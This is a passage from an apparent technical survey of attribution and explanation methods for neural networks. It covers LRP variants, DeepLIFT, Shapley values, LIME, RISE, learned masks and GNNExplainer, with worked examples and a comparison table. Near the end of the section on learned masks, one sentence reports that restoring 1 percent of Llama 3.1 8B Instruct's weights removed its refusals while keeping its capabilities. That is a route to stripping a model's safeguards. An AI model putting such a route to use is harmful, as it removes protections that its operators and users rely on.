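This equivalence also lets a program compute LRP in a single backward pass, by modifying the gradient at certain layers and multiplying the result by the input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes the epsilon rule this way. But the equivalence also means that the basic rule has no advantage over gradient × input on plain ReLU networks. Any advantage of LRP there has to come from the other rules, which need their own justification.

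### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues considered justifying the scores with a Taylor expansion of the whole network. This requires finding a nearby image at which f is zero and multiplying the gradient there by the difference between the original image and this one. A suitable image is hard to find. The nearest one may look identical to the original, so the difference is uninformative, while one between the original and an image of another class may not look like a natural photograph.

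In 2017, several of LRP's inventors proposed deep Taylor decomposition, which expands one neuron at a time around a reference point x̃ where the neuron is zero. The expansion gives input i the share wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), and each rule corresponds to a choice of reference point. For example, the neuron h2 computes x1 − x2 while it is active. At (2, 1), the reference (0, 0) gives shares of 2 and −1, as in the basic rule. The reference (1, 1), which changes only x1, the input with the positive weight, gives shares of 1 and 0, as in the positive-only rule.

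This is also the main weakness of the argument. Both expansions are exact for h2, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either, even though the resulting scores for the network have opposite orders. Someone who likes a particular rule's heatmaps can then look for the reference point that produces that rule.

Another difficulty is that the expansion divides a neuron's activation, whereas LRP has to divide its relevance. Achtibat and colleagues get around this by treating the relevance as the activation times a constant. This works in the example network under the basic rule, because the relevances of h1 and h2 are always 1·h1 and −2·h2 while the neurons are active. Under the positive-only rule, h1 receives the whole output, h1 − 2·h2, which is a third of h1 at (2, 1) but all of it at (1, 2). The factor therefore changes with the input, and the expansion leaves out this change.

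*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) derives relevance propagation from an optimisation problem. The solution is the flow of relevance closest to a reference flow, among all flows that conserve the total, and each LRP rule corresponds to a different reference flow. The derivation gives conservation a firmer mathematical basis, but choosing a rule now means choosing a reference flow, and users still have to justify that choice.

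### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) makes the reference explicit and uses the same one for the whole network. It takes the change in output from the reference to the actual input, f(x) − f(x′), and divides it among the inputs. At a ReLU, it multiplies the signal from the layer above by the ratio of the neuron's change in output to its change in input, instead of by the gradient as in backpropagation.

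With the reference (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives (−2, 3) for the example network, because every change from the reference equals the activation. With the reference (1, 2), the number entering h2 rises from −1 to 1 while the output of h2 rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1/2. The inputs differ from the reference by 1 and −1, and each accounts for half of the change in h2. Multiplying by the weight of −2 gives each input −1. The number entering h1 is 3 in both cases, so the ratio is undefined and DeepLIFT uses the gradient, which passes 1 to x1 and −1 to x2. The totals are (0, −2), the same as for integrated gradients with this reference.

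DeepLIFT also solves the problem of the flat part of 1 − ReLU(1 − x). When x goes from the reference 0 to 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is again 1/2, and x receives the full credit of 1. Unlike integrated gradients, DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. This happens because the rules work on individual neurons, and different arrangements of neurons can compute the same function. The objection became more important with transformers, which contain long chains of multiplications.

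### Attention and normalisation

Transformers are the standard architecture for language models and also common in vision. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. In an attention layer, the network compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from the others. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights A that add up to 1, and the output O = A·V is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors V. Normalisation layers rescale each vector to a standard size.

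The earlier LRP rules divide a sum of activations with fixed weights, but in attention both the weights A and the values V depend on the input, and neither softmax nor normalisation is a simple weighted sum. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main reasons for unreliable explanations. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the values, so it leaves out how the input determined which tokens the network attended to. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations also skipped the ordinary feed-forward layers between the attention layers.

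AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, sends relevance through the attention weights as well. It handles the three operations as follows:

- **Products.** When two activations multiply each other, each receives half of the relevance. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so the two have an equal claim, and the rule conserves relevance.
- **Softmax.** If xᵢ is an input to the softmax, sᵢ the corresponding output and Rᵢ the relevance arriving there, the input receives xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢΣⱼRⱼ).
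- **Normalisation.** Relevance passes through unchanged.

The softmax rule does not strictly conserve relevance. With inputs of 1 and 0, the outputs are about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input receives 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 and the second receives nothing. The remaining 0.73 is assigned to a hidden bias term. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that each output of a softmax with N inputs is 1/N even when all the inputs are zero, so part of the output does not come from the inputs. They also report that most earlier attempts to enforce conservation in the softmax were numerically unstable.

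For normalisation, they expanded around zero, which loses no relevance. Expanding around the actual input, as they did for softmax, would let the bias absorb about 99 percent of the relevance. Both choices are reasonable, but each depended on which reference point gave usable scores, and this freedom to choose makes deep Taylor decomposition a weak justification.

The better argument for AttnLRP is its performance. Achtibat and colleagues removed words from Wikipedia text in order of relevance and measured the effect on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient × input 0.18. On the vision transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and CP-LRP with the gamma rule scored 6.06, so the gamma rule accounted for most of the improvement there.

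LRP also assigns relevance to neurons inside the network. Achtibat and colleagues gave a small language model the prompt "Ice bears live in the", which it continued with "Arctic", and found a highly relevant neuron that responded to texts about cold. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another that they had linked to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. The two changes together altered the output, but the researchers would need to switch off the cold neuron alone to show how much the original answer depended on it.

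### Objections to AttnLRP

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. Its example is x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), which equals 24. The scores are (6, 6, 12) if the network first computes x1·x2, but (12, 6, 6) if it first computes x2·x3. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one input to zero lowers the output by the full 24.

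An experiment on images of handwritten digits compared AttnLRP scores for two versions of a small attention network without softmax. The versions computed the same function in different orders, so a method that depended only on the function would have given scores with a correlation of 1. The correlation was 0.79, so the order of computation affected the AttnLRP scores.

You et al. also compared the scores with leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and records the change in the output. For a BERT model classifying sentences from film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. They suspect that AttnLRP's softmax rule explains its lower correlation. When several inputs to a softmax are large and similar, a small change to one of them may have little effect even though removing it would have a large effect, which the rule's linear expansion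 misses.

However, this does not make CP-LRP more faithful in general. On longer reviews, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. When You and colleagues removed many tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short texts and CP-LRP on the long ones. Leave-one-out can also make an important token look unimportant when another token carries the same information.

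The list of components that need rules may also be incomplete. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers break conservation because they ignore positional encoding, the part of the network that represents the order of the tokens.

### DynamicLRP

Until recently, each new architecture needed its own LRP code. The software for AttnLRP, for example, contains a modified copy of every model it supports. DynamicLRP, which Lee and Millan Arias introduced in December 2025, avoids this by defining rules for elementary operations such as addition, multiplication and matrix multiplication. Deep learning libraries already record these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients, and DynamicLRP follows the same graph backwards.

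The graph stores only the values that the gradient requires. The gradient of a + b is 1 for both terms, so the library doesn't need to keep a and b, but an LRP rule needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP therefore creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds a stored value. From there it recalculates a and b, divides the relevance and applies the postponed steps.

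DynamicLRP, with rules for 47 types of operation, could handle 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 image, text and audio models without model-specific code. In removal tests on the image classifier VGG16, it scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP library. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46. DynamicLRP used more memory than the other method in both cases. The vision transformer test skipped the softmax, so it did not test the softmax rule.

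Almost every operation has a rule, but the rules are not necessarily right. For the sum a + b, Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute values of a and b, the same formula that Bach and colleagues used as their counterexample. If a = 3 and b = −2, both terms receive relevance of the same sign, although one raises the sum and the other lowers it. Transformers add the output of each layer to its input, so this case comes up throughout the network.

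### Explaining the failures of language models

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to study why language models make mistakes. They explained the difference between the wrong token's logit and that of a correct alternative, rather than the wrong token's logit alone, so anything that supports both tokens equally cancels out.

In the example network, the second class from the guided backpropagation example, g = 2·h1 − h2, scores 5 at (2, 1), higher than the first class, f. The basic rule gives relevances of (2, 3) for g, (−2, 3) for f and (4, 0) for the difference g − f. Because x2 contributes equally to both classes, only x1 explains why g scores higher.

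Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models, with up to 4 billion parameters, on benchmarks for following instructions, acting as an agent, mathematics and coding. They looked for the first wrong token in each failure, using suggestions from four other language models and human checks. They kept only failures where an alternative token would correct the answer and the logit difference was more than 1. Only about 196 failures, or a fifth, met these criteria. Most of the others were excluded because the researchers could find no suitable alternative. The results therefore provide little evidence about mistakes that no single token can repair.

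In one failure, a model was told to write a travel plan without commas but used a comma anyway. The researchers compared the comma with the alternative "and". In the smallest model, the word "commas" in the instruction hardly counted against the comma, but in a larger model it clearly did. Underweighting a relevant word in this way was the most common pattern.

The researchers could explain 34 of 57 usable failures in instruction following, mathematics and coding with only a heatmap over the input. For the rest, they traced relevance between tokens from layer to layer. The sample sizes in their agreement checks imply that, with both tools, they could explain 18 of 21 failures in instruction following but only 5 of 16 in mathematics. In one unexplained case, the model got a digit wrong when calculating a power of 1.0175. A heatmap can show that the model used the number, but not where its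 arithmetic failed.

These counts depend on people judging whether a pattern looks like a reason for the error, so they measure plausibility more than faithfulness. Two annotators initially agreed on only 47 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark, and reached 88 percent agreement on the coding failures after discussing their criteria. A test on 60 failures provides stronger evidence. The researchers hid the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. On average, they had to hide 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient. The small gap between the two LRP methods suggests that the disputed softmax rule made little difference here.

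Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, used AttnLRP scores to change a model's answers. Models that describe images or sounds sometimes mention things that are not there. To reduce this, their method adjusts the model's internal keys and values at each step of an answer so that more relevance falls on the image or sound and less on the text. For the image model LLaVA-1.5, this raised average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs from 79.8 to 87.9 percent. In longer captions, it reduced the share of sentences with an invented object from 52 to 42.7 percent, but the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects actually present.

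## Perturbation methods: occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and learned masks

Most perturbation methods need only the network's outputs with and without parts of the input, whereas gradient methods and LRP need its weights or gradients. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 explanation methods into one framework with three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to turn the measurements into scores.

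If zero is the replacement value, the example network has only four possible outputs: f(2, 1) = 1 with both inputs kept, f(2, 0) = −2, f(0, 1) = 1 and f(0, 0) = 0. The methods below differ mostly in how they combine these four numbers.

### Occlusion

Occlusion, the simplest of these methods, removes one part at a time:

score of part i = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced).

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs to check whether their network was recognising objects or relying on the surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". If the ball stayed visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

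The method takes one model call per position of the square, plus one for the original image. A 64 by 64 square moved in steps of 8 pixels has 441 positions in a 224 by 224 image. The user chooses the size of the square, the step and the replacement value.

In the example network, occlusion gives x1 a score of 1 − 1 = 0 and x2 a score of 1 − (−2) = 3. The scores add up to 3, although the output is 1. The surplus comes from an interaction between the inputs. Starting from (0, 0), adding x1 alone changes the output by −2 and adding x2 alone changes it by 1. Without an interaction, the output would therefore be −1. The interaction adds 2. It arises in h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), because x2 can lower h2 only when x1 has made it positive. Removing either input removes the interaction, so occlusion counts it in both scores, giving −2 + 2 = 0 for x1 and 1 + 2 = 3 for x2.

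When inputs duplicate each other, occlusion instead underestimates their importance. For f = max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), removing either input alone doesn't change the output, so both score zero even though together they produce the whole output.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Features enter one at a time, and each gets credit for the change it causes when it enters. The Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

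φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where d is the number of features and S runs over all sets without feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S enter before i.

The example network's two inputs can be added in two orders. If x1 enters first, it changes the output by −2, and x2 then changes it by 3. If x2 enters first, it changes the output by 1, and x1 then changes it by 0. Averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of −1 for x1 and 2 for x2, which add up to the output of 1. Each input gets half of the interaction, whereas occlusion gives each of them all of it. Both results are valid. Occlusion's score of 0 correctly predicts the effect of setting x1 alone to zero, which the Shapley value of −1 does not, but only the Shapley values divide the output between the inputs.

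In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to model outputs. Their uniqueness theorem shows that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores must match the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features.

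The theorem takes v as given, so it does not settle what "missing" means. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the expected output given the known features, but in practice they usually approximated it by drawing the missing features independently of the known ones. The definition and the approximation can give very different scores. If x1 is always twice x2 in the training data, knowing either input reveals the other. Either one alone then gives an expected output of 1, so both get the same score. If the average output is below 1, that score is positive, even for x1, which scored −1 under zero replacement. By the same reasoning, a feature the network does not use can get a high score because it is correlated with one the network does use.

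Covert and colleagues argue that the conditional definition is the only one consistent with the rules of probability. Sarpong and Commey cite researchers who reject it for almost all purposes because it confuses association with causation, and others who prefer it because independent replacement creates inputs that never occur. Independent replacement seems better for finding out what the network responds to, since it cannot credit a feature that the network ignores, but it relies on the network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

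Exact Shapley values require the output for all 2ᵈ sets of features. For an image divided into 64 segments, that is more than 10¹⁹ model calls (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022, *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*). Programs therefore sample feature orders. According to *Selective Explanations* (2024), m orders of d features take md + 1 calls. In the example network, a single order gives x1 either −2 or 0, so the average over m random orders has a standard deviation of 1/√m, or 0.1 for 100 orders. Pairing each order with its reverse can reduce this error, and here one pair gives the exact answer.

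*IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which explains models that control robots, tested sampled Shapley values on artificial problems small enough to solve exactly. With 128 sampled feature orderings, the average error was below 0.03. At that setting, sampling needs fewer model calls than full enumeration only when there are at least 11 features.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near one input with a linear model that people can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide a text into words or an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The algorithm then has four steps:

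1. Make N copies of the input with random parts removed, for example by greying out superpixels.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original, so that similar copies count more.
4. Fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if not, by minimising Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))².

The coefficients wᵢ are the scores. To keep the explanation short, LIME gives at most K parts a non-zero score. The user chooses the parts, the replacement value, the distance, the kernel width σ, N and K.

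The kernel width determines how LIME divides the interaction. If we fit the linear model to all four versions of the example input and halve a version's weight for each input removed, the scores are about (−0.67, 2.33). Equal weights give the Shapley values, (−1, 2), and as the weight of the altered versions approaches zero, the scores approach occlusion's (0, 3). With the halved weights, the linear model predicts 0.78 for the original input instead of 1, and completeness does not hold.

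Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The explanation highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject, and so revealed a fault in the data that the accuracy score did not show. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

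LIME cannot express every reason for a prediction. If a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro", no set of superpixels can explain the prediction, because the colour covers the whole image. If the model is strongly non-linear even near the input, no linear model will fit it well, but the user can check the fit on the perturbed copies. LIME was also slow in 2016, when one explanation for the image classifier Inception took about 10 minutes.

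Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values when it includes every set and has no limit on the number of scores:

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|)·|S|·(d − |S|)],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The method is called Kernel SHAP. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly on both and so restores completeness. With 15 features, a set of 1 or 14 features has 1,716 times the weight of a set of 7. LIME, by contrast, gives the least weight to sets that keep few features, because they are furthest from the original.

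For d features, sampling one feature order and its reverse takes about 2d model calls, while a pair of Kernel SHAP samples takes 2. *Shapley Values* (2025) reports that sampling orders gives less variable estimates than Kernel SHAP for the same number of samples, but recommends Kernel SHAP when model calls account for most of the computation.

### RISE

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides many parts of an image at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score a pixel by the average output over the random masks that leave it visible:

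Sᵢ = (1 / (p·N)) Σₙ f(x ⊙ Mₙ)·Mₙ,ᵢ.

Here Mₙ is the nth mask, ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value, and p is the probability that a pixel stays visible. Masking pixels independently could cause odd responses from the network and would require far more samples. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw masks on a 7 by 7 grid, enlarge them with smooth edges and shift them at random. They used 4,000 masks for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. The user chooses the grid, p, the number of masks and the replacement value, and can easily set the replacement value by accident. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that masking an image after preprocessing replaces pixels with whatever colour preprocessing maps to zero, which may not be black.

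With all four masks equally likely, RISE gives x1 in the example network a score of −0.5, the average of 1 and −2, and x2 a score of 1, the average of 1 and 1. RISE does not compare these averages with the output when the pixel is hidden. A pixel that the network ignores therefore scores the average output over all masks, which is usually not zero. The scores are useful for ranking pixels, but their signs do not show whether a pixel counts for or against a class.

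ResNet50 detected both sheep and a cow in one photograph, and RISE attributed the "cow" output to a black sheep. Petsiuk and his co-authors also removed pixels from ImageNet photographs, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the average probability of the predicted class as they did so, where lower is better. For ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122, Grad-CAM 0.123 and occlusion 0.142. RISE may have had an advantage because it computes its scores by darkening pixels, much as the test removes them.

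### Learned masks

Instead of sampling masks, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the best one by gradient descent. A mask m gives each pixel a value from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept). A deletion mask removes as little as possible while lowering the class score as much as possible:

minimise λ·Σᵢ(1 − mᵢ) + f(x with mask m).

A preservation mask keeps as little of the input as possible while keeping the score high. It minimises λ·Σᵢmᵢ − f(x with mask m), where λ sets the trade-off between the size of the mask and its effect. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that deletion masks usually mark fewer pixels, because it takes less to destroy the evidence for a class than to maintain it.

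For any λ below 3, the best deletion mask in the example network removes x2 and keeps x1, which lowers the output from 1 to −2. With a small λ, the best preservation mask keeps all of x2 but only half of x1, which gives f(1, 1) = 2, twice the original output. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019), keeping about 15 percent of a porcupine photograph likewise produced a higher score than keeping all of it. A preservation mask can therefore show what would increase the network's confidence.

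The search can also exploit quirks of the network. In Fong and Vedaldi's examples, one mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to find. They reduced the problem by blurring pixels instead of replacing them with a constant or noise, learning a coarse mask, penalising abrupt changes and shifting the mask slightly at random. Learning a mask took 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, so this method needs gradients.

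The extra penalties also make a mask harder to interpret, because its size depends on their weights. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi instead fix the area and look for the mask with the greatest effect. They repeat this for six areas, with 1,600 steps each, and report the smallest area that reaches a chosen score. They take this to show that no smaller mask would be enough, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best mask.

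### What removal assumes

All these methods assume that the removed part has a meaningful substitute. If the replacement value is grey, the method can't show whether grey pixels matter, as Fel and colleagues note. Integrated gradients has the same problem with black pixels when the reference is black. Blur keeps some of the original information, and noise adds new patterns. A generative model can fill the gap with something realistic, but the explanation then depends on that model as well as the one being explained.

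The methods also assume that the model's response to the altered input helps explain its original output. A photograph with a grey square may be an out-of-distribution input. If the score falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar input, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The choice of replacement value also affects tests that grade explanations by removing features.

Fel and colleagues calculate bounds on the model's outputs for every change within a small radius of the input, which avoids having to remove parts of it. A group of pixels scores highly if holding it fixed makes it much harder for changes elsewhere to alter the classification. The method covers all these changes without sampling, but it measures robustness to small changes rather than the effect of removing part of the input.

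### The price of a black box

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so one program can explain a neural network, a random forest or a model behind a company's interface. They don't need a backward rule designed for the architecture, and they give two networks that compute the same function the same scores if the samples are the same. They are also useful as a control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares explanations designed for particular architectures with RISE, on the grounds that these explanations add no faithfulness if RISE is just as faithful.

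A perturbation explanation can take thousands of model calls instead of one backward pass, and sampling makes the scores vary from run to run. Petsiuk and colleagues found background noise in some RISE maps even with thousands of masks. Language models add more variation when they generate words by random sampling. *llmSHAP* (2025) reports that reusing a stored answer for each set of features restores completeness but can make the model seem more predictable than it is.

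### Perturbation methods for large language models

*TracLLM* (2025) notes that sampled Shapley values perform poorly with few orders and require a lot of computation with many, especially for long contexts. To reduce the computation, *SPEX* (2025) assumes that most interactions between words are negligible and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to choose masks that reveal the few large ones. It can handle more than 1,000 features, but can fail if the interactions are not sparse.

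*ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) adds the observation that when several words interact, smaller groups of them usually do too. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts, then extracts the important interactions from the trees. On four datasets, it reconstructed the outputs 20 percent more faithfully than methods that score features separately, with a tenth of the model calls that SPEX needs. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) is more cautious about SPEX's results on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The evaluation on those questions relied partly on overlap with words that people had marked as evidence, which measures plausibility.

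Learned masks were first applied to pixels and are now also applied to components inside language models, such as attention heads. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns one score for each component. At each training step, the method draws a random number k, mostly keeps the k components with the highest scores, and shifts the others towards their values on a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model still prefers the original answer. Varying k produces one ranking for all mask sizes, whereas the two older mask methods tested in the paper needed a separate mask for each size and about 50 times as much compute.

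On a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, their method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures how strongly the kept components favour the right answer, relative to the full model. A score far above 1 means that they exaggerate the full model's preference, so a higher score does not mean that they reproduce its behaviour more closely. The method also ranks components for a task across many prompts, not for a single output. The ranking can still guide changes to a model. In a version that scored individual weights, restoring 1 percent of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before fine-tuning was enough to remove its refusals while maintaining its capabilities.

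### The methods side by side

In the table, d is the number of parts in the input and m is the number of sampled orderings. A call runs the model once, and a pass runs it forwards and backwards.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Signed | Completeness | Cost | Scores at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Gradients | Sensitivity indicates importance | No | No | 1 pass | (1, 3) |
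| Deconvolutional network | Internals | Only positive backward signals matter | Unreliable | No | 1 pass | (1, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | Internals | Only positive signals through active neurons matter | Unreliable | No | 1 pass | (1, 1) |
| Gradient × input | Gradients | The gradient stays constant down to zero | Yes | In ReLU networks without biases | 1 pass | (−2, 3) |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | Gradients | The reference is neutral | Yes | Yes | 20–300 passes | (−2, 3) |
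| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | Gradients | Rapid changes in the gradient are noise | Optional | No | About 50 passes | (−0.84, 2.84) |
| Grad-CAM | Internals | One weight per feature map is enough | No | No | 1 pass | 1 for the whole input |
| LRP, basic rule | Internals | Credit follows signed contributions | Yes | Yes, counting biases | 1 pass | (−2, 3) |
| LRP, epsilon rule, ε = 0.5 | Internals | Cancelling contributions need damping | Yes | Approximate | 1 pass | (−0.63, 1.46) |
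| LRP, gamma rule, γ = 1 | Internals | Positive contributions deserve more weight | Yes | Yes, counting biases | 1 pass | (1/3, 2/3) |
| LRP, positive-only rule | Internals | Negative contributions can be ignored | No | Yes, counting biases | 1 pass | (2/3, 1/3) |
| AttnLRP | Internals | Two multiplied factors deserve equal credit | Yes | Not through softmax | 1 pass | Not applicable: no attention |
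| DeepLIFT, zero reference | Internals | The reference is neutral | Yes | Yes | 1 pass | (−2, 3) |
| Occlusion | Outputs | Parts can be judged one at a time | Yes | No | d + 1 calls | (0, 3) |
| LIME, weight halved per removal | Outputs | The model is nearly linear around the input | Yes | No | 1,000–5,000 calls | (−0.67, 2.33) |
| Shapley values | Outputs | Interactions should be shared over all orders | Yes | Yes | 2ᵈ calls, or md + 1 if sampled | (−1, 2) |
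| RISE | Outputs | Important parts raise the average output when visible | No | No | 4,000–8,000 calls | (−0.5, 1) |
| Learned deletion mask | Gradients | One small mask can represent the decision | No | No | 300 passes or more | (0, 1), where 1 means removed |

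## GNNExplainer and other explanations of graph networks

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as its input. A graph consists of nodes, such as the atoms in a molecule or the users of a forum, and edges that link them, such as chemical bonds or replies. The network's output can depend on which nodes are linked as well as on each node's properties, so an explanation may have to cover both.

### Message passing

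A GNN keeps a vector of numbers for each node, which at first holds the node's features. In each layer, every node receives messages from its neighbours, combines them by taking their sum, mean or maximum, and computes its next vector from the result. One layer of a graph convolutional network, a simple and common type of GNN, is

H′ = ReLU(Λ·H·W),

where each row of H is the vector of one node and W contains the trained weights, which are the same for all nodes. The matrix Λ represents the graph. It has a positive entry for every pair of linked nodes and zeros elsewhere. It usually also links each node to itself, so that a node keeps some of its own information.

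After one layer, a node's vector depends on its direct neighbours, and after two layers it also depends on their neighbours. To classify a node, the network turns that node's final vector into logits. To classify a whole graph, it first combines the final vectors of all the nodes.

A GNN uses the input graph in every layer, whereas an ordinary network receives an image only at the first. Gradient saliency and LRP usually trace the output back to the features in the first layer and score only those. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) point out in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* that edges without features then get no score, even though the presence of an edge is information. Node scores do not fill this gap, since they don't show whether a node matters by itself or because of its connections, as Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) explain in *Higher-Order Explanations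 of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*.

To explain a prediction in terms of a graph's edges, researchers can give each edge a weight ω that multiplies its message. All the weights are 1 in the original graph, so adding them doesn't change the prediction. Researchers can then compute the prediction's gradient with respect to an edge's weight, set the weight to 0 to remove the edge, or search for the weights that best preserve the prediction.

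### GNNExplainer

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) searches for a small subgraph and a few node features that are enough to produce the prediction. In one hypothetical example, a GNN predicts from a social network that someone will take up basketball, and the explanation is a group of that person's friends who enjoy ball games. The method is similar to the preservation masks for images, but it masks edges and node features instead of pixels.

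The method starts with the computation graph, which contains all the nodes and edges that can affect the prediction. Within it, Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph G and node features X that have the highest mutual information with the predicted class Y:

MI = H(Y) − H(Y | G, X).

H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the network's prediction is. The term H(Y) is constant because the network and the original input are fixed. Maximising the mutual information therefore means finding the subgraph for which the prediction is least uncertain.

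Trying every subgraph is impractical, since even 50 edges have about 10¹⁵ subsets. Ying and colleagues therefore give each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights by gradient descent. They run the network once on this weighted graph, although in theory they should average the entropy over many random subgraphs. The mathematical argument for this shortcut assumes that the network is convex, which deep networks are not. Ying and colleagues justify it by reporting that it often led to good explanations in their experiments.

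GNNExplainer also replaces the entropy with the cross-entropy, −log P(predicted class), in the objective it optimises. The entropy would be low even for a subgraph on which the network confidently predicted a different class, whereas the cross-entropy is low only if the network still gives the original class a high probability.

GNNExplainer can learn a mask for the node features at the same time. This mask hides the same features in every node of the subgraph. Setting hidden features to zero could make an important feature look irrelevant if its value was already close to zero, just as black pixels can look irrelevant when the reference image is black. The method therefore replaces hidden features with values drawn at random from the data.

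Without further constraints, the best mask might keep most of the graph. GNNExplainer therefore adds two penalties. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write the loss for the edge weights as

−log P(predicted class) + α·Σω + β·H(ω).

The size penalty, α·Σω, pushes every weight towards 0 at the same constant rate. The entropy penalty, β·H(ω), pushes weights above 1/2 towards 1 and weights below 1/2 towards 0, but has no effect on a weight of exactly 1/2. Because the weights start at 1/2 on average, the entropy penalty mostly speeds up movement that the rest of the loss has started.

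After the optimisation, GNNExplainer removes the edges with low weights and returns the rest as the explanation. For real data, Ying and colleagues limited the subgraph to size 10 and the features to 5. When the prediction concerns a single node, the subgraph tends to be connected, because information from a detached edge cannot reach that node. An explanation of a whole graph can consist of several separate pieces. If users expect a single piece, such as a chemical group, they can keep only the largest.

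One of the datasets contained Reddit discussions, with users as nodes and replies as edges. For question-and-answer threads, the subgraphs showed two or three users, each linked to many others. This pattern makes sense if a few experts answer most of the questions, but that is evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model.

### A case with two neighbours

Suppose a node has two neighbours, A and B. A sends the message 3, B sends −1, and the node's logit is their sum, 2. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), turns this into a probability of 0.88 for the predicted class. There are four possible subgraphs:

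| Edges kept | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.88 |
| A only | 3 | 0.95 |
| B only | −1 | 0.27 |
| None | 0 | 0.50 |

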